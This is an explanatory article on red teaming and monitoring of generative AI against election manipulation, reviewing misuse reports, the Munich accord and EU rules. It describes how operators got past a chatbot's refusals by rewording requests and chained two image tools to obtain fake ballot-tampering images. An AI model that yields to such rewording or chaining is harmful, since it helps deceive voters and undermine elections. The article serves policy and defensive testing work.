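# Red teaming and continuous monitoring as safety requirements for generative AI in elections

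## The two safeguards and where they act

Red teaming and post-deployment monitoring are two safeguards against the use of generative AI to manipulate elections. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system do what it should not, usually before its public release. Post-deployment monitoring, which European Union texts call post-market monitoring, means watching how the system behaves and how people use it after release. Companies do some of both voluntarily, and some laws now require them.

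Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, produce new text, images, audio or video, mostly in response to a plain-language request (a prompt). In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "foundation models" for the large general-purpose models underlying these systems, which developers train on huge datasets. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and makes it available. Its safeguards are all the measures that limit misuse, from trained refusals and filters to monitoring and account bans.

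The name "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) dates it to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union in American exercises. In both accounts, an army has some of its own people play the enemy and look for weaknesses in its plan. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems.

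Most AI developers encountered the term "red teaming" only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to Singh and colleagues, most exercises so far have had four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the system and test later systems. In practice, the third step is mostly manual or automated prompting.

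Red teaming differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring. Benchmark scores are comparable because every model gets the same questions, but a benchmark cannot find a weakness that nobody thought to test for. A red teamer adapts each attempt to the last answer. Red teaming can also test more than the model. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes its aim as emulating real attacks on whole systems, which would include the filters and other software around the model. However, red teaming results are hard to compare. If a team succeeds on 5% of its attempts, the model may be robust, or the testers may have lacked imagination. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates measure safety at all, and notes that automated attack programs have made red teaming harder to distinguish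 from benchmarking.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found red teaming valuable but poorly defined. They argued that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues point out that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, because users and attackers change their behaviour afterwards. This is the case for monitoring, which deals with real misuse, but only once it has begun.

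### From prompt to voter

A hypothetical case shows where each safeguard can act. Someone wants fewer people to vote in the eastern half of a county. In the planning stage, four days before the election, this person asks a chatbot which precincts are furthest from their polling places and how the county words its public notices. In the production stage, the chatbot drafts a false notice that flooding has closed three polling places and moved voting there to Wednesday, an image generator puts the notice on county letterhead, and a voice tool reads it in the county clerk's voice. In the distribution stage, forty fake accounts post the image in neighbourhood groups while an automatic dialler plays the recording to households. Persuasion happens, if at all, when a voter hears the message at home and decides whether to vote on Tuesday.

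| Step | Who can observe it | What can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The provider, through its record of prompts | Refusals that red teamers have tried to break before release; classifiers (programs that sort prompts, outputs or accounts into categories) that flag the user |
| Production | Each provider, for its own piece | Refusals and output filters; provenance marking, meaning watermarks or signed metadata that show where content came from |
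| Distribution | The platform; outside observers, where posts are public | Detection of fake accounts; labels and removals |
| Persuasion | The voter; the election authority, once people ring to ask; a provider, if the voter asks a chatbot | Official corrections; accurate chatbot answers |

None of the parties in the table sees the whole chain. The image provider sees a county notice but may not know about the voice clone. The platform sees the forty accounts but not the prompts. The election authority may be the last to find out, from confused callers.

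Gaps between providers are already a practical problem. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. The testers asked Runway, a media generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway produced the scene but swapped the ballots for ordinary mail. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which changed the mail to ballots when asked. A red team that tested Runway alone might have counted the swap as a successful safeguard.

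Open-weight models and AI agents also change who can see what. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model outside the provider's control. If the person in the example uses one, the provider has no record of prompts and no account to ban, so most of the work falls to the platform and the election authority. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can give the provider more visibility. If a hosted agent opens the forty accounts and does the posting, the provider can see distribution that it would otherwise miss.

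In a March 2026 letter to technology companies, Virginia senator Mark Warner (2026) divided the work similarly. He asked the makers of generative tools to mark their output, share detection methods and look for impersonation campaigns that use their products. His separate list for platforms included screening uploads for those marks and exchanging information on manipulated content. Neither list includes testing a model before its release.

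### Hostile users and honest voters

The person who wrote the flood notice is a hostile user, while the voter in the kitchen, who may well ask a chatbot whether the polling place has really closed, is an honest one. A system can fail with either, and these failures need different tests.

To test for hostile use, the tester plays the operator, tries pretexts and rewordings, and records how often the system produces something usable. A refusal counts as a pass. To test the answers that voters get, the tester asks voters' questions in their own words and checks the replies against the rules in the voter's county. Here a refusal may well be a failure, since the voter leaves without the information. Slanted answers are harder to score than false ones, because there is no official source for the correct balance between two candidates.

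Singh and colleagues point out that "adversarial" testing sometimes means imitating a malicious attacker and sometimes means putting a model under any unusual strain, including tests of its factual accuracy. So a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed its model for elections when it has done only one of these kinds of testing.

In tests that ran from February to August 2026, the Brennan Center took false claims from the profiles and feeds of election deniers and put them to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why a bribed election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. But when the testers asked for fake images, video and audio, every tool they tried produced something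 convincing. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise such fakes, including ones they had made themselves. This matters for the voter in the kitchen, who might upload the county notice and ask whether it is real.

Millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information and to create it, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

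### Why elections are a special case

Most software companies can repair a flaw after releasing a product, but in an election the repair may come after the vote. In September 2026, after AI-generated posts with false news about his health went viral, Georgia senator Raphael Warnock asked what would happen if someone put up a page spreading such false news hours before a vote (Office of Senator Raphael Warnock, *Warnock Calls Out AI Developers, Social Media Companies, After Bizarre Health Hoax*, 2026). Monitoring is weakest in those hours. If an investigation gets the fake accounts banned two days after the polls close, people who stayed home because of them have still lost their vote.

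Test results, and any certificate based on them, can also go out of date before people vote. When the Brennan Center repeated its image prompts in October 2026, Gemini no longer added a visible watermark to its images, as it had in the spring, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

Voting rules vary by place and change over time. In Verified Voting's open letter *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), civil society groups warned that redrawn districts and changes in election law had left voters confused about where and how to cast a ballot. An answer that was right at the last election, or is right in the next county, can send a voter to the wrong place. The problem is worse in languages other than English because, according to Majumdar and colleagues, most red teaming is still done only in English.

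Much legitimate political activity also looks like misuse. To persuade voters, campaigns write to young parents in one tone and to pensioners in another, and they attack their opponents. Satirists invent quotes for politicians. A request for a worried mother's monologue about school closures could come from a candidate's speechwriter or from someone who runs fake personas, and the prompt alone is not enough to tell which. A strict filter therefore also refuses legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal.

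Providers have different rules on campaign use. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that OpenAI's election statement banned "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate but seemed to allow other campaign work, although the company's formal policy banned political campaigning outright. Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibited campaign use. A tester has to know which rule applies before calling any output a failure.

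The extent of the damage so far is disputed. Warner concedes in his letter that the fakes of 2024, which included robocalls in a cloned voice of President Biden, largely failed to affect the elections meaningfully. The argument for safeguards rests more on how much the tools have improved since then than on proof that AI has changed an election's outcome.

### The Munich accord and its aftermath

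Technology companies made their best-known joint promise at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reported that Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and other companies had made a voluntary pact to take "reasonable precautions".

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covered only convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates or officials or misinform people about when, where and how to vote. Read literally, this excludes written text, such as fake news articles and posts by fake personas. The accord also excluded models intended mainly for business customers. Signatories promised to assess their models "to understand the risks they may present", but the accord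 set no method or threshold and did not require them to publish results. Platforms would seek to detect deceptive content on their own services and to protect satire and political expression when acting on it. None of the eight steps committed signatories to monitoring how people used a released model, and the commitments ran only "through 2024".

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the 27 signatories had reported in reply to an inquiry from Warner, on the accord's website, and in answer to the Center. About 85% gave Warner at least some information, but fewer than half reported through either of the other two channels. On average, the companies' reports addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments. The Center did not check these claims and had little means of doing so, because the accord contained no agreed metrics and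 no provision for an outside audit. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also criticized the lack of concrete benchmarks for progress.

After the accord expired, each company decided for itself what to do about the 2026 US midterms. OpenAI published a plan that builds on the 2024 commitments, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*. Anthropic also published a plan, with some detail on its testing. By June, Bernard could find no update from Microsoft for the new cycle, nothing in Meta's election statement about safeguards for its own AI models, and no clear election policy at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

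Complaints from Congress grew sharper as the vote approached. In August, 18 lawmakers wrote to Meta about its rollback of election safeguards (Graham, 2026, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*). In October, senior Democrats accused the industry of "backsliding" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). Warner wrote to 25 companies about their promise to take down or label AI fakes and told reporters, "They have hugely failed at this." *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reported the remark 13 days before the election.

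Warner was a candidate in that election and so had a stake in it, but outside testing gives the verdict some support, at least for images. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. That company was probably OpenAI, because ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring but now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

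## Which kinds of manipulation the safeguards must cover

In January 2024, robocalls in a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The Munich accord covered this kind of fake. Most of the misuse that AI companies have reported since then looks different. Much of it is text or software, and some of it would seem like ordinary office work if the request had come from anyone else.

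The safeguards must cover at least seven kinds of manipulation, based on documented cases. Apart from the robocalls, the examples here come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on people who misused the company's chatbot, Claude.

- False voting instructions, as in the robocalls.
- Impersonation of candidates and officials. Besides Biden's cloned voice, there is the Iranian propagandist who had Claude write messages in the official voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson.
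- Fake personas and news sites. A French advertising agency ran about 70 sites with invented reporters.
- Voter profiling, which a platform aimed at Malaysia offered for every constituency in the country.
- Forged documents and dossiers. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic produced fake Ministry of Defence letters.
- Sustained one-to-one persuasion. Operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran.
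- Software that runs fake accounts, again from the platform aimed at Malaysia.

The list includes the conversations in Iran, although they were unrelated to any election, because someone could use the same method on undecided voters. Experiments have also found that chatbots can shift political views.

### The platform aimed at Malaysia

A single product combined four of the seven misuses. Anthropic removed an account whose users had built, with Claude's help, a commercial platform for manipulating elections. It found clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform. The sellers presented it as a defensive tool against disinformation, but in their own documentation they described it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

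The operators loaded census figures, election data and millions of voter records into the platform. They used these to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, looking for ways to exploit race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in the country's politics.

The platform also managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its software "warmed up" each account by making it behave like a real person's before using it, and regularly renewed its cookies and internet address to avoid detection. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for running and tracking the accounts, where a user could set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not name a customer behind it. The dashboard for another senior official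 recorded millions of views and likes, but those figures came from the operators' own software and Anthropic could not verify them.

*Malaysia Pulse* was a fake news site whose web address dates from May 2026. Its software copied stories from real Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times, and published them under invented bylines. The site also took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets such as Sputnik and Xinhua, removed the source, and presented them as independent Malaysian reporting.

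Finally, the operators produced fake intelligence dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil society organisations. Claude's research found nothing to support the allegations against the people named.

Claude fully or partly refused some of this work. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, apparently without success.

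The refusals are the most instructive part of the case for test designers. A tester who scored this account's requests one at a time would have recorded several refusals as passes, even though the operators ended up with a working platform. Anthropic does not say how much the refusals slowed them down.

### Russian memos and Iranian bylines

On 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the US midterms, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The report describes two influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT users involved in both operations. It named the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

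Dark Clark, a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT, mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Some of its work also seemed designed to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

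Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes an operation whose members used ChatGPT mostly to write reports on their activities for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. A minority of the work was openly deceptive. Antoniuk mentions scripts for audio clips and forgeries presented as leaks, and some of this material appeared online. A few of the operation's false claims became so widely known that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

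The memos described a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators controlled it through an invented woman, "Mia Clark", and used her name to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

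The operation's widest success began in May 2026, when the operators, by their own account, emailed schools from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and after a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

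The memos are poor evidence of anything else, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Some activities they claimed, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, had earlier been linked to Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. Anthropic tied its Central African case to the same network, and Lautman notes that in July investigators found Politology had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude.

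The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more for the content itself. They polished long articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran, and drafted emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. The names included "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Sophia Gonzalez", and most of the invented writers supposedly lived in the United States, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, ran almost 100 of these articles. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21, and one of the invented writers posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up to write.

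Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such convincing English a few years ago. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a company for hire but could not identify the company. Another of the names, "Michael Harrison", had come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The articles kept appearing for another seven months.

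### What a test for false claims would miss

Many of the requests in these cases contained no false claim. The operators asked for a dashboard, a new version of a real news story, smoother English, a pitch to an editor or a memo to the boss. A red team that only asks a model for fake news about a candidate and counts the refusals does not test how the model handles such requests.

An earlier Russian case is even plainer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website claimed famous experts such as Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT wrote none of the site's articles. The operators used it for posts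 promoting the site, replies to other people's posts, some German-language commentary, and logos for Telegram channels. A tester looking at one of the promotional posts would see an advertisement for a research institute.

Even if a model refuses an obviously manipulative request, the user may ask it to help with other parts of an influence operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and those reports helped OpenAI see how large the effort was.

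Refusing every request of this sort would not be sensible, because marketing firms also track likes, newspapers rewrite agency copy, and political parties study census data. But some features have few innocent uses, such as software that ages a thousand accounts before use and keeps changing their internet addresses. Red teamers can ask for such features directly, then ask again in milder words after a refusal, as the operators of the Malaysian platform did. They can also give a coding agent the whole project instead of a single prompt. Other requests point to manipulation only in combination over weeks or months, which a provider can detect only by monitoring. Linvill said of the Russians' memos that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

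Monitoring can also miss parts of an operation that uses several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that people misusing AI increasingly seemed to do this. For instance, a returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be meant for another company's model. OpenAI could read the prompts but would have no record of the finished videos.

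The table shows the division for each misuse. "Monitoring" here means monitoring by the provider. Platforms and outside researchers may be able to find some of what the last column lists.

| Misuse | What red teaming can reveal | What only monitoring can reveal | What neither can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False voting instructions | Whether the model will write a fake official notice | That someone is asking for such notices about a real election | How many voters received the notice and stayed at home |
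| Impersonation of candidates and officials | Whether filters stop a real person's face, voice or official style | Which people users are trying to imitate, and how often | Fakes from open-weight models or another provider's tools |
| Fake personas and news sites | Whether the model will invent reporters, or slant a real story and remove its source | One user rewriting hundreds of stories for many sites | Articles that people copied by hand, as on the Burke Institute's site |
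| Voter profiling | Whether the model will sort voters by race or religion and suggest how to exploit it | Real voter records in a user's files | What a customer later does with the profiles |
| Forged documents and dossiers | Whether the model will draft a fake leak, or drop its warnings when told to | A user rewording the same dossier after each refusal | Whether an editor or a school believed the forgery |
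| Sustained one-to-one persuasion | How the model behaves in a long conversation with a simulated voter | Many conversations that follow the same hidden instructions | Whether the other person changed their mind or their vote |
| Software that runs fake accounts | Whether a coding agent will build warm-up and evasion features | The link between the code, the voter data and a political target | What the accounts do once the software no longer needs the model |

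### How far the operations reached

AI companies usually rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure that Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later became an investigator at OpenAI. In Category 1, the content stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it typically appears on several platforms but doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts. In Category 3, there are signs that real audiences on several platforms have picked it up. In Category 4, it crosses into other media, such as newspapers or radio, and in Category 5, public figures respond to it or pass it on. Category 6 covers operations that lead to a policy response or involve a call for violence.

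Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category 2, despite its 1,000 accounts. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category 3. It put the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Iranian comments in Category 2, which suggests that getting past an editor counted for more than the number of fake commenters. Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation OpenAI has disrupted.

The facts behind that last rating are less alarming than the rating suggests. According to NPR, the operation ranked so high because a political figure had responded in public. An email from a fake address had prompted one member of the European Parliament to respond about a school event in Peru. The scale measures how far a story travels, not how many people believed it or how much AI contributed.

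Anthropic found that most of the operations' content drew little or no authentic engagement. The content with the widest real reach was distributed by state media over radio and television. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI, which has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, sees a similar pattern, in which operations that place material in real news outlets tend to reach wider audiences than those that rely on fake accounts.

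Nimmo had said much the same in May 2024, when none of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) scored above Category 2. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Nimmo as saying that AI could help with volume and translation, but not with the main problem, distribution. The more recent cases mostly support this. The Iranian articles are a partial exception, because better English seems to have got them into print, so AI did help with their distribution.

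The low scores are only partly reassuring. Anthropic broke up several operations before they could build an audience, so their reach is a poor guide to what they might have achieved. Both companies can describe only the operations they caught, and Anthropic says it picked out its most notable and novel cases. Someone who uses an open-weight model would not appear in either company's figures. The companies are also rating the reach of operations that used their own products, so low scores reflect well on them.

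### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The clearest link between a provider's case and a particular vote is in Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Anthropic found that the same person had amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the election. Similar headlines appeared on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and other pro-Kremlin publications reprinted its story. But the one Telegram post that Anthropic could match exactly to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and the company could not tell how much of the outlets' total production had passed through Claude. The party that Sandu founded kept its majority, but nobody in the case measured whether the claims cost it votes.

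There is less evidence from elsewhere. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, summarised Russian cases in Africa from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The subjects included electoral processes in Burundi and Cameroon, and campaign scenarios for Madagascar with ideas for inciting protests. This is again planning work, which a test for false claims would not detect.

Several foreign operations touched on US politics in the midterm year but had limited success. American readers were among the main targets of the French agency's network of news sites, which Anthropic put in Category 2. The Iranian articles dealt less with American politics than with the war. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described Chinese-origin accounts that hid their identity while campaigning against new data centres in the US, and found no meaningful breakout. None of these cases shows an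 effect on the midterm results.

The false posts about Senator Warnock's health, by contrast, went viral. Average reach is therefore a weak guide to the risk in any one race. A single hoax that spreads widely in the last days before a vote may matter more than thousands of articles that nobody reads.

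## What current law requires

Neither EU law nor US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to test their models for election manipulation. The closest official text is a set of guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2024, six weeks before the European Parliament elections.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates these services, they fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. If people can use such a service to make deceptive AI content, paragraph 39(d) recommends red-teaming exercises "with a particular focus on electoral processes" before the provider releases the AI system. The provider should use both its own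 staff and outside experts, document the exercises, and release the system in stages to limit unintended consequences. For released systems, paragraph 39(e) recommends continual monitoring and performance metrics, including metrics for the factual accuracy of answers about elections.

Under other paragraphs, election measures should be running one to six months before the electoral period and continue for at least a month after the vote. Moderators should know the local language and politics. The provider should also rehearse its emergency response, again with red teaming, so that it can act quickly on something like a faked recording of a candidate. After the election, it should review how well its measures worked and publish a version of the review.

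The guidelines leave the hardest choices to the company. They don't set a pass mark, a minimum number of attempts or a list of misuses to try, and the measures for generative AI apply only as far as they are technically feasible. A company could say it had followed paragraph 39(d) after spending one afternoon asking its model for fake news about candidates with two outside experts present.

### The duties behind the guidelines

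The binding rules are in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires designated services to assess their systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that stem from how a service works or how people use it. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires the services to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. It also allows the Commission to issue guidelines on these measures, but the guidelines have no legal force of their own.

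The Commission's guidelines are close to a "comply or explain" rule. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*, a service that does not follow the guidelines must prove that its own measures are "equally effective". If the Commission has doubts, it can request more information or open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

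A company that skips red teaming does not break the law by that alone, but it would have to show that another measure worked equally well. It is hard to think of anything else that would reveal, before release, how a model responds to someone determined to misuse it. Before deciding which deceptive but legal AI content to ban, the company must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, including political expression, parody and satire.

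Smaller services have no such burden. For them the guidelines are only a possible "source of inspiration".

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

For more than two years, these rules reached generative AI mainly where it was part of a service that the Commission had already designated. ChatGPT was outside them until 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and mitigating risks to electoral processes. France's presidential election is due a few months later, in the spring. ChatGPT's designation applies only to ChatGPT, so it adds no duties for the companies behind Claude or Grok.

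It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT its designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but in an ordinary chat the model may answer without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that these are only part of its user base. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from the other functions.

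Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its conversational one. The Commission has split a service this way before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. Stan adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield.

On the narrow reading, which covers only the search function, OpenAI would have to examine the answers that voters get but could leave out much of the hostile use. A voter who asks where to vote and gets an answer that ChatGPT has put together from web pages is using search. The Iranian operators who had ChatGPT polish articles for invented journalists may never have used it, and someone who wants forty posts in forty different voices does not need it.

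Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still be covered, because Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Even if that argument fails, they think the assessment must look at how OpenAI designed and trained the model, because this affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it ranks them. The broader reading makes practical sense because the same model produces both kinds of answer in the same window, and a red team would have trouble testing one without the other. But the Commission will have to settle the matter as it supervises the service, and it may not do so before the first election after January.

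### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates models instead of services. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

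The article makes red teaming a binding duty but does not mention elections. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

The law addresses elections through a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that providers can use to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drawn up by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion,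 deception or personalised targeting. The definition adds that the capability to do this could undermine democratic processes.

For each risk, a signatory goes through the following steps before release.

1. It writes risk scenarios, which are descriptions of how the harm might come about. One might be that an operator uses a coding agent to build and run a thousand fake accounts before a national election.
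2. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents. The Malaysian platform would be an obvious source.
3. It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods. Red teaming is one example in the Code, along with question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted.
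4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the result with risk tiers that it defined in advance, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable.

After release, the signatory monitors the model for signs that the risk is no longer acceptable. The Code lists possible methods, such as collecting user feedback and watching public forums and social media for patterns of use.

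Under the Code, testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people misusing it in the scenario, and must give it the tools it would have in real use. In the fake-account scenario, they would have to reword refused requests, as the Malaysian platform's operators did, and test a coding agent with access to files and the web. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations, which would rule out the one-afternoon exercise.

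However, the signatory chooses the scenarios. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of them, at an "appropriate" level of detail, and none has to involve an election. A company could study how its model might manipulate a head of government or talk users into a fraudulent investment without examining its effects on voting.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also fits some election misuse poorly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The false flood notice in one county does not require an advanced model or a large population, though it might decide a close local race. A voice-cloning tool may do more damage in an election than a frontier chatbot, yet the compute used to train it may well fall far below the threshold for Article 55.

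#### Is the Code too vague?

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls the Code's treatment of elections "too vague". The Partnership, a network of organisations that support democracy, wants the Code to have a separate risk category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", as the Digital Services Act does. Under that category, the Code would name threats such as synthetic voice calls that discourage turnout, fake news about voting procedures, and forged election records. The Partnership also wants limits during elections on features such as deepfakes and very fine-grained personalisation.

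It attributes this partly to the drafting process, reporting that only 11% of participants came from civil society while nearly half came from industry, and that the deadlines were too short for small organisations to contribute properly.

The Partnership slightly understates what the Code contains. Besides the passage on harmful manipulation, an appendix lists democratic processes and false content among the examples signatories draw on when they look for further risks. But listing something as an example to consider does not amount to requiring a test for it, so the Partnership's main complaint still holds.

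There is a reasonable case for the Code's loose wording. The drafters wrote that because AI develops so quickly, it is important to interpret the Code by its purpose, so that it stays "effective, relevant, and future-proof". Specific wording can leave out threats, as the Munich accord did by covering only audio, video and images. A detailed list written in 2024 would have had red teams look for cloned voices but miss the dashboards for fake accounts. Limiting features would also affect parties and satirists who use them lawfully.

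Loose wording is hard to enforce. If a provider tests three scenarios and none concerns an election, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has to argue that the testing was not "appropriate", which the provider can dispute. The Code could keep its broad definition and add a few election scenarios as a minimum, which the AI Office would update from reported cases. Providers would still have to look for unlisted threats.

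#### Who signed

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here. TechInformed reported that the first list included no Chinese companies, and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models.

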